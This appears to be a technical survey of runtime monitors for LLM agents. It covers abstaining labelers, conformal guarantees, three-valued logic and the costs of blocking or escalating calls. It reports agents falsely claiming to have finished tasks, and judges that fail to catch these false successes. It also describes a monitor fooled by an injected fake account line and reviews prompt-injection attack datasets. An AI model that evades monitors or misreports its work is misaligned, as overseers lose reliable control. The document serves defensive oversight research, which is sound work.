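If the model gives no usable probability, the labeler can ask it the same question several times and abstain when the answers differ. *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?* (Mao, 2026) puts the usual number of samples at 5 to 10, and the computation required grows in proportion to that number. Agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct if the model misreads the text in the same way every time.

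*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared several such scores for language-model judges that pick the better of two chatbot answers. The paper's own method asks the judge twice, with the answers in swapped order, and averages the two probabilities. Each score was measured by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgment gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Across four models and three datasets, the averaged probabilities scored 0.69 to 0.82. Confidence that the judge stated as a number scored 0.45 to 0.50, so thresholds on that number would pick abstentions more or less at random.

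### Coverage and selective error

For a labeler that may abstain, coverage is the share of requested labels that it gives, and selective error is the share of those labels that are wrong. A labeler can lower its selective error by answering only the easiest cases, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage.

Suppose a labeler that must answer gets 40 of 1,000 labels wrong, and we let it abstain on 100. If it picks those 100 at random, they include about 4 of the errors, and the selective error stays at 4% (36 of 900). If the 100 include 30 of the errors, the selective error falls to 1.1% (10 of 900).

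### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction sets the thresholds from data and comes with a guarantee. For a yes-or-no label it works as follows:

1. Collect n calls for which people have checked the correct label.
2. For each, compute how implausible the labeler found the correct label, for example 1 minus its probability.
3. Choose an error level α, sort these numbers from low to high, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
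4. At a new call, keep every label whose implausibility does not exceed the cutoff.

The result is a set of labels. {true} means true, {false} means false, and {true, false} means unknown. If the set is empty, the labeler should also return unknown. The manager's reply gives 0.3 for "true" and 0.7 for "false". With a cutoff of 0.8, both stay in the set, so the label is unknown.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) uses such a set as a shortlist of candidate answers, and the judge then picks one or abstains. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and Hammer, 2026) applies conformal calibration to the basic conditions of a temporal monitor for robots.

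The set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α if the new call is exchangeable with the calibration calls, meaning that their order carries no information. This guarantee is an average over all calls, including those where the set is {true, false} and cannot be wrong. If α is 5% and the labeler abstains on 80% of calls, all the errors fall on the other 20%, so up to a quarter of the labels it gives may be wrong.

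Badshah and colleagues bound the selective error instead. They choose the loosest threshold at which the accepted judgments in the calibration data pass a test. For a 10% target, the test requires at least ten correct judgments, plus nine more for each wrong one. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people compared in pairs, their four judge models were wrong in 22% to 27% of cases when they could not abstain. With the 10% target, just under 10% of accepted judgments were wrong, and coverage ranged from 25% for the smallest model to 54% for the largest. With a 5% target, these two models answered only 2% and 7% of cases. Preferences between chatbot answers are partly a matter of taste, so a labeler for customer data may do better.

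A second attempt before abstaining can recover some coverage. The judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation, and it answers more cases than a judge that abstains immediately, under the same kind of guarantee. A labeler that has seen only a truncated tool output could likewise fetch the full version.

### From one call to a whole run

A labeler can make many judgments in a run, so the chance of at least one error can be much higher than the chance of an error in a single call. The union bound limits it to at most the sum of the chances for each call, whether or not the errors are independent. If each of 50 label sets omits the correct label with probability at most 0.1%, the chance that at least one does is at most 5%. When every set contains the correct label, the facts are among the completions that the monitor checks, so a definite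 verdict is correct. The chance of a wrong definite verdict is therefore also at most 5%.

At α = 0.1%, the procedure above needs at least 999 calibration calls before it can exclude any label. Raising α to 2% makes the union bound for 50 calls 100%, which provides no guarantee.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that exchangeability fails between steps that depend on the history of the run. A developer can avoid this problem by drawing one random calibration call from each of many runs. The developer can instead calibrate on whole runs, scoring each run by its worst call. The guarantee then covers every call in a new run at once, without a union bound, and 19 runs are enough for a 5% level. However, the cutoff is looser, so more labels come out unknown. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent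 Representations* (2026) reports results for both kinds of calibration, which it calls "random-time" and "episodewise".

Both kinds assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs. An attacker who writes messages to fool the labeler breaks this assumption. A monitor that blocks calls can also break it, because the agent then does things it never did during calibration.

### The arithmetic of fifty calls

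Suppose a labeler must judge a proposition on each of 50 calls in a run, and it abstains 2% of the time. If the abstentions are independent, the chance of at least one unknown label in the run is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Suppose a labeler abstains on 2% of propositions, and 0.5% of the labels it gives are wrong. If it had to answer every time and was wrong half the time on that 2%, its error rate across all propositions would rise from 0.49% (0.98 × 0.5%) to 1.49% (0.49% + 0.02 × 50%).

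| Chance of at least one … | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown label, if the labeler may abstain | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| wrong label, if the labeler may abstain | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| wrong label, if it must answer | 14% | 53% | 95% |

Over 50 calls, abstaining cuts the chance of at least one wrong label from 53% to 22%, but 64% of runs then contain at least one unknown. Unlike wrong labels, unknowns are visible in the record.

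The benefit of abstaining depends on which propositions the labeler abstains on. If it abstained at random and 0.5% of its labels were wrong, abstaining would lower the chance of at least one wrong label in a run only from 22.2% to 21.8%, and 64% of runs would contain an unknown.

### When errors come together

Independence is a convenient assumption, and often a false one. A log file that fails to load can leave every label in a run unknown, and a model that takes "noted" for an approval will do so each time the manager writes it. For two labels that are known with probabilities p₁ and p₂, a formula that Lin and colleagues apply to agents' steps gives the chance that both are known:

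p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.98, the chance of at least one unknown is 4% if ρ = 0 and 3% if ρ = 0.5.

Over 50 calls the range is much wider. With a 2% abstention rate, the chance of at least one unknown in a run can be anywhere from 2% to 100%. It is 2% if unknowns always come together, since 2% of runs then consist entirely of unknowns and the rest have none. If they are spread as evenly as possible, every run has exactly one, so the chance is 100%. For the labeler that must answer, the chance of at least one wrong label ranges from 1.5% to 74.5%.

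Lin and colleagues measured the effect on an agent's actions in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. If errors were independent, the error rates at each step would imply that 49.0% of runs were free of errors after 20 steps. The actual figure was 62.2%. Labelers may behave differently, but the same measurement is easy to make on a set of checked labels.

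Positive correlation thus means that fewer runs are affected, but each affected run has more unknown or wrong labels. This can help with unknowns, since one recovered log file may supply ten labels. But it makes wrong labels harder to catch by resampling, because a second sample from the same model tends to repeat the mistake.

### Which unknowns reach the verdict

The 64% is the chance of at least one unknown label, but an unknown label affects a verdict only if no other label overrides it. Rule B depends on the label of a only at the call just before each customer-data email. In a run with three such emails, three labels of a matter, and the chance that at least one is unknown is 6%. Rule A depends on the labels of a at every call before the email. If 50 calls precede it and none is labeled an approval, a single unknown label among them leaves the rule undecided, so the full 64% applies.

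A developer can reduce that number by having code label proposition a as false wherever the tool cannot return an approval. In the example run, only the two `ask_manager` calls would then need a language model.

Other labels can override both an unknown and a wrong label, but a wrong label can also override other labels, which an unknown never can. One false "approved" at any of the 50 calls makes Rule A permanently true, regardless of the labels at the other 49.

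### Do language models abstain in the right places?

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested whether a monitor's abstentions fell on wrong answers more often than chance. Agents answered questions with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, and the monitor withheld an answer after a second tool error or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. Gurram ran each task with and without the monitor, then checked how often the unmonitored agent had been wrong on the tasks where the monitor abstained. The table gives results for three open-weight models on 300 tasks each.

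| Model | Tasks with an abstention | Error rate on those tasks | Error rate on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27% | 30% | 45% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13% | 40% | 43% |

The monitor reduced the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer, for example from 55% to 31% for Qwen2.5-7B, but random abstention at the same rate would have reduced it to 25%. These figures rely on a crude text match to judge correctness, and Gurram found that the match agreed with human graders no better than chance. For a fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, Gurram could rescore the runs against the true tool results. The unmonitored agent had been wrong on 100 of the 186 tasks where the monitor abstained, whereas 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 that the agent got wrong.

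The failure of Gurram's monitor shows why a falling error count is poor evidence that a labeler abstains well, unless we compare it with the count under random abstention. The monitor follows fixed rules, so its failure isn't evidence about a language model's own uncertainty.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether language models can tell "false" from "unknown". In its opening example, a record shows that a service has passed its tests but does not mention approval to deploy it. The statement "the service has approval" is false if the record of approvals is complete, and unknown if the record may have gaps. Each of the 320 scenarios appears in three versions that differ only in which kinds of fact are guaranteed to be recorded completely: none, all, or only those listed.

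Six models got between 71% and 99.9% of the single questions right. They got all three versions right in 18% to 99% of the 192 scenarios where the rule changes the answer. Most errors were needless answers of "unknown". When only the listed kinds of fact were complete and the question concerned one of them, Mistral Medium 3.5 correctly answered "false" 57% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 62%. When the question concerned any other kind, both always correctly answered "unknown". In a version with actions, these two models asked for more information in 22% to 23% of the cases where they should have refused. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no errors in either test, so a language model can do the task. The six models did not include the strongest proprietary ones. A developer can also avoid the problem by having code apply the completeness rule and having the model label only what the text states.

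*AbstentionBench* (2025) points to the opposite fault, abstaining too little. When models abstained, they were usually right to, but they often answered questions that have no answer, and larger Llama models did no better. A labeler may abstain too much on one proposition and too little on another, so a developer needs to measure abstention separately for each proposition.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied a case close to proposition g, whether a call wrote an audit entry. In a "false success", the agent reports completing a task but the database lacks the corresponding change. Advani gave five judge models about 300 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, and used several prompts to ask for a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence. The best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, and the judges relied on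 confident closing messages. On AppWorld, where the judges read a list of the agent's calls, the best AUROC was 0.54. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on τ²-bench, and one based on the sequence of calls reached 0.95 on AppWorld, both on tasks absent from their training data.

Advani's judges could not abstain, so the study tests the score rather than abstention itself. But the score ranks cases so poorly that no pair of thresholds can separate the reliable labels from the doubtful ones. Recalibrating the scores does not help either. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated one agent's forecasts of its own success, the forecasts matched the average success rate almost perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Advani's judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. For g, a query to the ticket system's database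 would be more reliable than any of these judges.

### Degrees of belief instead of one unknown

The labels so far discard most of what the labeler knows. For example, a reply that nobody could read and a reply that two labelers read in opposite ways both become U. *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle) distinguishes these cases. Its logic gives each proposition an "opinion" at each step, made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A separate base rate records how likely the proposition is before any evidence.

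An opinion can be computed from counts. With r observations in favour and t against, belief is r/(r + t + 2), disbelief is t/(r + t + 2), and uncertainty is the remaining 2/(r + t + 2).

| Evidence on the manager's approval | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 for, 1 against | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 9 for, 9 against | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 18 for, none against | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

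In the second row, more evidence might settle the question. In the third, the evidence is plentiful but conflicting, so a person should probably decide. Repeated samples from one model are not independent observations, so counting them is a poor measure of the evidence.

The monitor computes "and", "or" and "not" by arithmetic on opinions. For "always" and "eventually", it merges the opinions from successive steps with a fusion operator that the developer chooses. It then applies thresholds to turn the merged opinion into a verdict of satisfied, refuted or inconclusive, for example satisfied once belief reaches 0.8. The running time grows with the length of the run times the size of the rule, as in Kleene evaluation.

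The choice of fusion operator can change the verdict. Herd and colleagues ran their monitor with three operators on an artificial sequence of 80 opinions on "the situation is safe", in which belief is high, drops suddenly and then recovers. The monitor found "always safe" satisfied with two of the operators, because the good evidence outweighed the drop, and refuted with the third.

That behaviour makes sense for a lasting condition that a sensor observes many times and sometimes misreads. It suits Rules A, B and C badly, since each email is a separate event and one unapproved email breaks Rule B however many approved ones surround it. Herd and colleagues mention but do not develop a reading that treats each step as a separate event. Their logic omits "until" and has no past operators, so a developer could restate Rule B with "next" but could not write Rule A directly.

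Thresholds can again turn missing information into a definite verdict. In their experiments, Herd and colleagues count "always" as refuted whenever belief is below 0.8, to keep the plots clear. An opinion of pure uncertainty then refutes the rule, just as a missing label does when a monitor treats it as false. One of the other decision rules they sketch avoids this by requiring high disbelief. But a verdict based on a threshold can still be wrong when every report is honest, because the opposite remains possible at a belief of 0.8. Such verdicts therefore have no counterpart to Basin and colleagues' theorem that new labels never change a definite verdict.

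Opinions seem more useful inside the labeler than in the temporal logic. The labeler can merge several readings of the manager's reply into one opinion, return true if belief is high enough or false if disbelief is high enough, and otherwise return unknown with the opinion attached. The monitor still works with three values, and anyone asked for the missing label can see whether the evidence was thin or contradictory.

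## How existing agent monitors treat a missing label

Most monitors built for language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 accept only true or false as a label. They differ in who produces the labels, which largely determines how often a label is missing.

### A language model as the labeler

TRAC, the system of Alamdari and colleagues, prompts a language model with a step from the agent's log to determine whether the step satisfies a given proposition. This labeler returns the set of propositions that hold, so it cannot answer "unknown", and any proposition it leaves out counts as false. The monitor then updates the rule by formula progression. If the rule reduces to true or false, TRAC reports "satisfied" or "violated". Otherwise it reports "not violated or satisfied yet", its name for the LTL3 verdict "?".

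TRAC's soundness theorem assumes a perfect labeler, one that assigns every relevant proposition and never assigns an incorrect one. If the labeler abstains, for example because it cannot tell whether a manager approved, it breaks the first condition, and the theorem no longer guarantees that a later "violated" verdict is correct.

Alamdari and colleagues expect some labels to be wrong, so a variant called TRAC with Reset restores the original rule after each definite verdict. This prevents one bad label from determining the verdict for the rest of the run. But the reset causes a problem for Rule A, which becomes "no customer-data email until an approval" in TRAC's future-only logic. In the example run, the clear approval at call 5 satisfies the rule, the monitor restores the rule, and the email at call 6 then counts as a violation. Resetting only after violations would avoid this.

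The main experiment used three text environments: a logistics puzzle about delivering packages by truck (Trucks), a cooking game (TextWorld) and a set of simulated science tasks (ScienceWorld). One rule in the cooking game requires an agent to examine an item in the step after taking it. Alamdari and colleagues collected logs from several agents and compared TRAC with language-model judges that searched the whole log for violations. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of reported cases that are correct with the share of actual cases found, and averaged the scores over 40 runs.

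TRAC had the highest F1 scores and beat the largest judges even with a small model as its labeler. Giving the judges the true labels at every step did not reliably help them, so their difficulty was mainly in reasoning about order. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind current models, which may judge order better.

The comparison also favours TRAC because the reference verdicts came from TRAC with Reset, run on labels computed by code. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labeling errors, while a judge lost points whenever its verdict differed from the monitor's, including when the reset caused the difference.

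The six labeling models had the following accuracy.

| Environment | Smallest model (Qwen-7B) | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 77% | 78–79% |
| TextWorld | 87% | 98–99% |
| ScienceWorld | 98% | 98–99% |

Even at 99% accuracy, a run with 50 independent labels has a 39% chance of containing at least one error. On Trucks, a larger model hardly helps. Some of the rules there depend on whether a loading area is free, which depends on earlier actions. If the labeler saw only the current action, the right answer for such facts would have been "unknown", which TRAC's format does not allow.

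Another version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. It samples possible continuations up to three steps ahead and intervenes if a violation looks likely, for instance by adding the remaining rule to the agent's prompt. In every combination of model and environment, at least one type of intervention reduced violations. A missing label would probably do less harm here than in an audit. If the labeler missed the manager's approval, the agent would be reminded to get it and could ask again.

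### Labels read from the calls themselves

Other systems avoid most missing labels by using code to read each label from the tool calls. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each call's name, arguments, result and position, and builds its propositions from tests on these fields. Developers can add tests, but each must return true or false. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the run and checks every rule it can already decide. It defers rules like C, which require something to happen eventually, until the run ends. AgentLTL has no similar way to handle a missing label.

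Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 workflow patterns, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The tools do integer arithmetic under names like `tool_a`, so the labels are always known. In the "block-and-warn" setting, the monitor rejects a call that breaks a rule but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. Compliance improved for five models and fell slightly for the other two, both strong models. A stricter setting, which ends the run after three violations of the same rule, gave the worst compliance for four of the seven.

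When block-and-warn stops a call because an approval is missing, an agent that really has permission can repeat the call. But agents rarely repeated a blocked call in these tests. If they behave the same way when the monitor is wrong, a mistaken block will usually stop a legitimate action.

AgentLTL also computes a compliance score, the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies. Elkoussy and Perez used it as half of the reward when training Qwen3-4B, a small model. On workflow patterns held out of training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. Mislabeling an approval does more harm when the score is used in training, because the model learns from the error. If the labeler had to read free text and counted every unclear reply as a refusal, compliant runs with unclear approvals would earn less reward.

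Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. It translates each rule into logical constraints and uses a solver to test whether the call would satisfy them. If not, the model has to generate a different call. The rules can refer to earlier calls, their outputs and the current state of the tools, which Agent-C queries directly.

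One rule for an online shop says that the agent must identify the customer before it opens an order. An earlier customer lookup must meet three conditions:

1. Its output is not the message "Error: user not found".
2. Its output matches the user ID of the order's owner.
3. The order exists.

Suppose the lookup times out and returns some other error message. The message meets the first condition because it is not the one the rule excludes, but it fails the second because it is not a user ID. The monitor therefore blocks the agent from opening the order. A rule with only the first condition would have let the agent open it. With two label values, the effect of a missing answer depends on how the developer phrases each test.

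On the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, every agent running under Agent-C followed the policy in 100% of cases. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose with Agent-C, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Querying the tools' state avoids many unknowns, but a manager's free-text reply has no corresponding database field. A company could create one by having managers approve requests through a form.

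### Why two values can be enough

The strongest evidence for using only two values comes from ContrAgent, a monitor by Xiao and colleagues. Its deterministic tests label every proposition true or false at each event. Each rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds.

Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, which gives customer-service agents written procedures in seven domains. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

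| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% | – |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

They also measured the effect of correcting the most influential label, which records whether the agent's main action succeeded. In 5,435 recorded runs with a violation, replacing this label with its true value raised the share of violations detected only from 75.1% to 75.4%. The monitor missed the rest because no contract covered them. Allowing the label to be "unknown" could hardly have improved detection, since even the true value added only 0.3 percentage points.

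This is a good argument for two values wherever code can read the facts from the call. It applies less to approvals and customer data, because the design keeps such propositions out of the rules. For τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for the 37 policy rules that can be checked from tool names, arguments and call order. They left out rules that need facts from the database, so those rules never get a verdict. A monitor with three values could include them and still reach a definite verdict on every run where the relevant labels are clear.

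Contracts offer a rough substitute for an unknown label. A developer could add the assumption that every reply from `ask_manager` contains a clear approval or refusal. A reply such as "Should be fine, I think" would then break the assumption, and the report would attribute the failure to the environment rather than the agent. But when ContrAgent scores a finished run, a broken assumption excuses the agent from the whole contract, whereas an unknown label affects only the emails that depend on it. For example, one vague reply at call 2 would also excuse an unapproved email at call 6, even after a clear refusal at call 5.

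### What recorded runs leave out

Kekatos and colleagues also label by code, using keywords in tool names, but they use runs recorded by other researchers. Five general rules require earlier approval for destructive actions, payments, disabling protections, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. If the keyword search finds no approval, their monitor, MonPoly, treats the approval condition as false.

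The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks in the AgentDojo recordings and 347 of the 483 attacks in STAC (71.8%). Two other monitors, VeriMon and DejaVu, flagged the same 347, so the choice of logic engine made no difference. On AgentDojo, whose runs contain no approvals, a keyword filter would have given the same verdicts. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule was triggered before the final harmful call, early enough for a live monitor to intervene.

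Kekatos and colleagues then counted how many recordings contain the information needed for rules about order. R-Judge, the third collection, has 571 labeled records of agent behaviour.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| user confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
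| timestamps | none | none | none |
| state before and after the call | none | none | none |
| whether the action is reversible | none | none | none |

Even a better labeler would help little on STAC, because only 3 of the 483 runs have an approval before the harmful step, when it could have made a difference.

More specific rules work better when the recordings contain the relevant facts. One such rule flags a bank transfer only if the payee never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, it reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo with a rule that also used each task's legitimate recipients. Across 22 models, it cut successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

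The payee rule has a weakness that abstention would not fix. Kekatos and colleagues added a single line, formatted like an account entry, that named the attacker's account. The monitor then accepted the payee in 94% of the banking runs it had flagged before, because the program read a false claim as true with high confidence. They stopped this attack by trusting a payee only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had made, and detection did not get worse.

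They propose that future recordings include twelve fields for each event, among them a timestamp, an approval identifier and the state before and after the call. These fields would supply many of the missing labels, but none of them marks information as unavailable. An empty approval field could still mean either that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval.

The two studies reach very different results on R-Judge, though neither monitor uses a language model at run time. The five general rules from Kekatos and colleagues, which were written for no particular benchmark, caught 23.6% of the unsafe records and raised false alarms on 16.3% of the safe ones. ContrAgent, whose contracts Xiao and colleagues derived from R-Judge's own list of risks, caught 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. How well the rules fit the data seems to matter a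 great deal, so any test of abstention has to hold the rules fixed.

### Three values before deployment

*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) uses three values, but for a different purpose. Its system analyses an agent's source code before deployment to find out what each tool could do, such as read a password or send data to an outside server. It describes each component by 19 core properties, 18 of which take the value YES, NO or UNKNOWN.

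In their running example, `get_news` stores a secret access token in memory that other tools share, and `sync_prefs` sends the contents of that memory to a preferences server. Neither tool looks dangerous on its own. The analysis determines whether `sync_prefs` may leak a secret as follows:

1. The code of `sync_prefs` alone does not reveal what the shared memory contains. The program therefore records "NO, or else YES if `get_news` writes a secret there".
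2. Until it has checked that condition, the condition counts as UNKNOWN. By Kleene's tables, "NO or UNKNOWN" is UNKNOWN.
3. The program finds that `get_news` does write a secret there. The condition becomes YES, and "NO or YES" is YES.
4. The program repeats such updates across all components until nothing changes. Any condition still open becomes UNKNOWN for good.

A settled value never changes during this process, because Kleene's tables are monotonic in information.

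In ACaM, UNKNOWN mostly marks a step that the analysis has not settled. The analysis may not have reached the condition yet, the condition may depend on input that exists only at run time, or the code may contain a construct that the analysis cannot resolve. ACaM also asks a language model about properties that need judgement, such as whether a branch checks the user's privileges, and the prompt allows it to answer UNKNOWN if it finds no evidence at all. The model then resembles an abstaining labeler, but it judges what a tool's code can do rather than what happened at a particular call in a run.

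On 24 agents that Santra and colleagues labeled by hand, ACaM reached an F1 score of 98.3%, averaged over the possible values. Without the language model it reached 93.4%, and the best language-model configurations without the code analysis averaged 81.4%. ACaM also reconstructed planted data leaks across several tools with a score of 0.980 out of 1, against 0.903 for the best alternative. Santra and colleagues built working exploits for ten of the weaknesses it found in real agents. These tests support combining code analysis with a language model, but none tests ACaM without the value UNKNOWN, so they do not measure what that value contributes.

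This kind of analysis could still help a monitor with the unknown label at call 4, which records whether `update_ticket` wrote an audit entry. If the code cannot write to any file, database or outside service, the label is false. If it can, the label stays unknown, because the tool may not have written an entry at this call.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a labeler forced to answer yes or no with the same labeler allowed to abstain, on the same rules and runs. The closest results compare imperfect labels with perfect ones. Xiao and colleagues made this comparison for one label read by code, and TRAC's scores measure the loss from using a language model instead of exact labels. These comparisons put an upper limit on the gain from better labeling, but they do not show how many errors a labeler would avoid by abstaining or how many useful verdicts it would lose.

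A direct test would need at least three versions of the monitor. The first would force an answer for every label. The second would let the labeler abstain and would evaluate the rule with Kleene's tables. The third, a control, would replace the same number of labels with "unknown" at random, to check whether the labeler abstains in the right places. For each version, the researchers would count missed violations, false alarms and verdicts left open.

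The test also needs runs with both genuinely approved actions and known violations. The τ-bench recordings contain approvals but no attacks, and AgentDojo's, which do contain attacks, have no approvals. Kekatos and colleagues recommend building a collection that combines τ-bench's form of conversation with AgentDojo's attack labels, which would suit this test well.

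## When abstaining is safer than guessing

Whether an abstention prevents harm depends on what the monitor does next. Suppose the agent proposes the email at call 3 and the labeler still cannot tell whether the manager approved. The monitor can allow the email, block it, or hold it and ask a person. Allowing it may leak a customer's data, while asking a person may take a minute of their time.

### What each choice costs

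Let q be the probability that the proposed call violates the rule. Allowing a violation costs L, blocking a lawful call costs B, and asking a person costs E. If the person always answers correctly, the expected costs are:

- **allow**: qL
- **block**: (1 − q)B
- **ask**: E

Asking is cheaper than allowing when q > E/L, and cheaper than blocking when q < 1 − E/B. It is therefore the best choice when

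E/L < q < 1 − E/B.

This range exists only if E/L + E/B < 1, which is the same as E < LB/(L + B). A monitor that cannot ask should block whenever q exceeds B/(L + B). At exactly that q, allowing and blocking both have an expected loss of LB/(L + B), which is the highest expected loss the monitor can face if it always picks the better of the two. If E is higher than this, asking is never the best option.

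If allowing a harmful call causes a loss of L = 100, blocking a harmless one causes a loss of B = 5, and asking causes a loss of E = 1, the monitor should decide based on q, the probability that the call is harmful. It should allow the call if q is below 1%, block it if q is above 80%, and ask in between. As E increases, the range in which the monitor should ask shrinks from both ends.

| Cost of a question (E) | Asking is best when q is between |
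|---|---|
| 1 | 1% and 80% |
| 3 | 3% and 40% |
| 4 | 4% and 20% |
| 4.5 | 4.5% and 10% |
| 4.77 or more | never |

The model that read "should be fine, I think" gave a probability of 0.7 that the manager had approved, so q is 0.3 for the email at call 3. The expected loss is 30 for allowing the email, 3.5 for blocking it and 1 for asking. If the loss from asking were 4, the monitor should block this email without asking.

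The probability q applies to the whole call, so it can depend on several labels. Suppose it is also uncertain whether the email contains customer data, and the labeler assigns that a probability of 20%. If the two uncertain propositions are independent, q is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. A labeler that sets a threshold for each label separately cannot account for this combined probability, so it should pass its probabilities to the monitor along with the "unknown".

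If L equals B, the range is symmetric around one half, as in Chow's rule. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) uses this version for agents, with a labour cost for each question and one error cost for any wrong decision. The monitor only has to determine which of the three regions q falls in, not its exact value, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Showing that q is below 1% still takes a large set of checked cases.

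Both thresholds are a special case of Yao's three-way decision theory, which derives regions for accepting, deferring and rejecting from a table of losses. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the theory to robots that receive instructions in plain language. It assigns a loss of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 to refusing a clear one. Asking a question has a loss of 1 if the instruction is clear but 2 if it is unsafe, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should ask when the probability of "unsafe" is between 5% and 60%. If the loss from asking were always 1, the upper limit would be 75%.

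On household instructions, Derner's method had an average loss of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, one of which only told the model the penalties. Derner's method carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, but it needed eleven model outputs per decision instead of one. Its advantage was smaller in new settings, where its losses were significantly lower in about half of the comparisons.

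Derner also found that the thresholds can fail in a simpler version that estimates the probabilities only from a vote among ten sampled answers. The vote is often unanimous, and every unanimous vote for "clear" gets the same probability, so all these instructions fall on the same side of the threshold. With two of six model configurations, this version never carried out a clear instruction.

### When "unknown" means "allow"

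If a monitor lets a call proceed whenever the verdict is unknown, a labeler that abstains on the hard cases lets through every violation among them. If the labeler had to guess instead and recognised 80% of those violations, only 20% would get through, although its selective error would be worse.

The table compares the policies on 100 hard emails, with the same costs as before. The guessing labeler is right on 80% of violations and 80% of lawful emails, and the person asked is always right.

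| Policy for the 100 hard emails | Total cost if 50 are violations | Total cost if 2 are violations |
|---|---|---|
| abstain, then allow | 5,000 | 200 |
| guess | 1,050 | 138 |
| abstain, then block | 250 | 490 |
| abstain, then ask | 100 | 100 |

Under these assumptions, abstaining and then blocking is better than guessing only when more than one in six of the hard emails is a violation. A developer therefore needs to know how often the labeler's hard cases turn out to be violations, and can estimate this by checking a random sample of abstentions.

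Some programs fail open by default, which means a request continues even if a check on it fails to run. In OpenAI's Guardrails library, a check that fails to run, for instance because of an invalid model name, counts as not triggered. The documentation calls this "fail-safe" mode, and a stricter mode raises an error instead. A developer who connects a labeler to such a library should find out what happens after a timeout, because in the default mode a crashed check and a passed check lead to the same action.

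### Failing closed as a worst-value default

A monitor that fails closed allows a call only if the verdict on that call is definitely true. To get that verdict, it should evaluate the part of the rule inside G at the proposed call, which for Rule A is (s ∧ c) → O a, rather than the whole rule over the whole run. After the doubtful email at call 3, Rule A as a whole may stay unknown forever, so a monitor that required a definite verdict on the whole rule would block even a harmless `read_record`.

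For Rule A, failing closed blocks exactly the calls that a two-valued monitor would block if it treated an unknown c as true and an unknown a as false, the worst values for the rule. The table shows this for an external email.

| Customer data (c) | Some approval so far (O a) | Kleene value | Fail closed | Value with c true and a false for unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | true | true | allow | true |
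| unknown | unknown | U | block | false |
| unknown | false | U | block | false |
| true | unknown | U | block | false |
| false | unknown | true | allow | true |

The same holds for every rule in which each proposition appears with only one polarity, because the worst values are then the labels that Bruns and Godefroid's pessimistic evaluation assigns. A developer who only wants to block doubtful calls can therefore keep an ordinary two-valued monitor and set each unknown label to its worst value by default.

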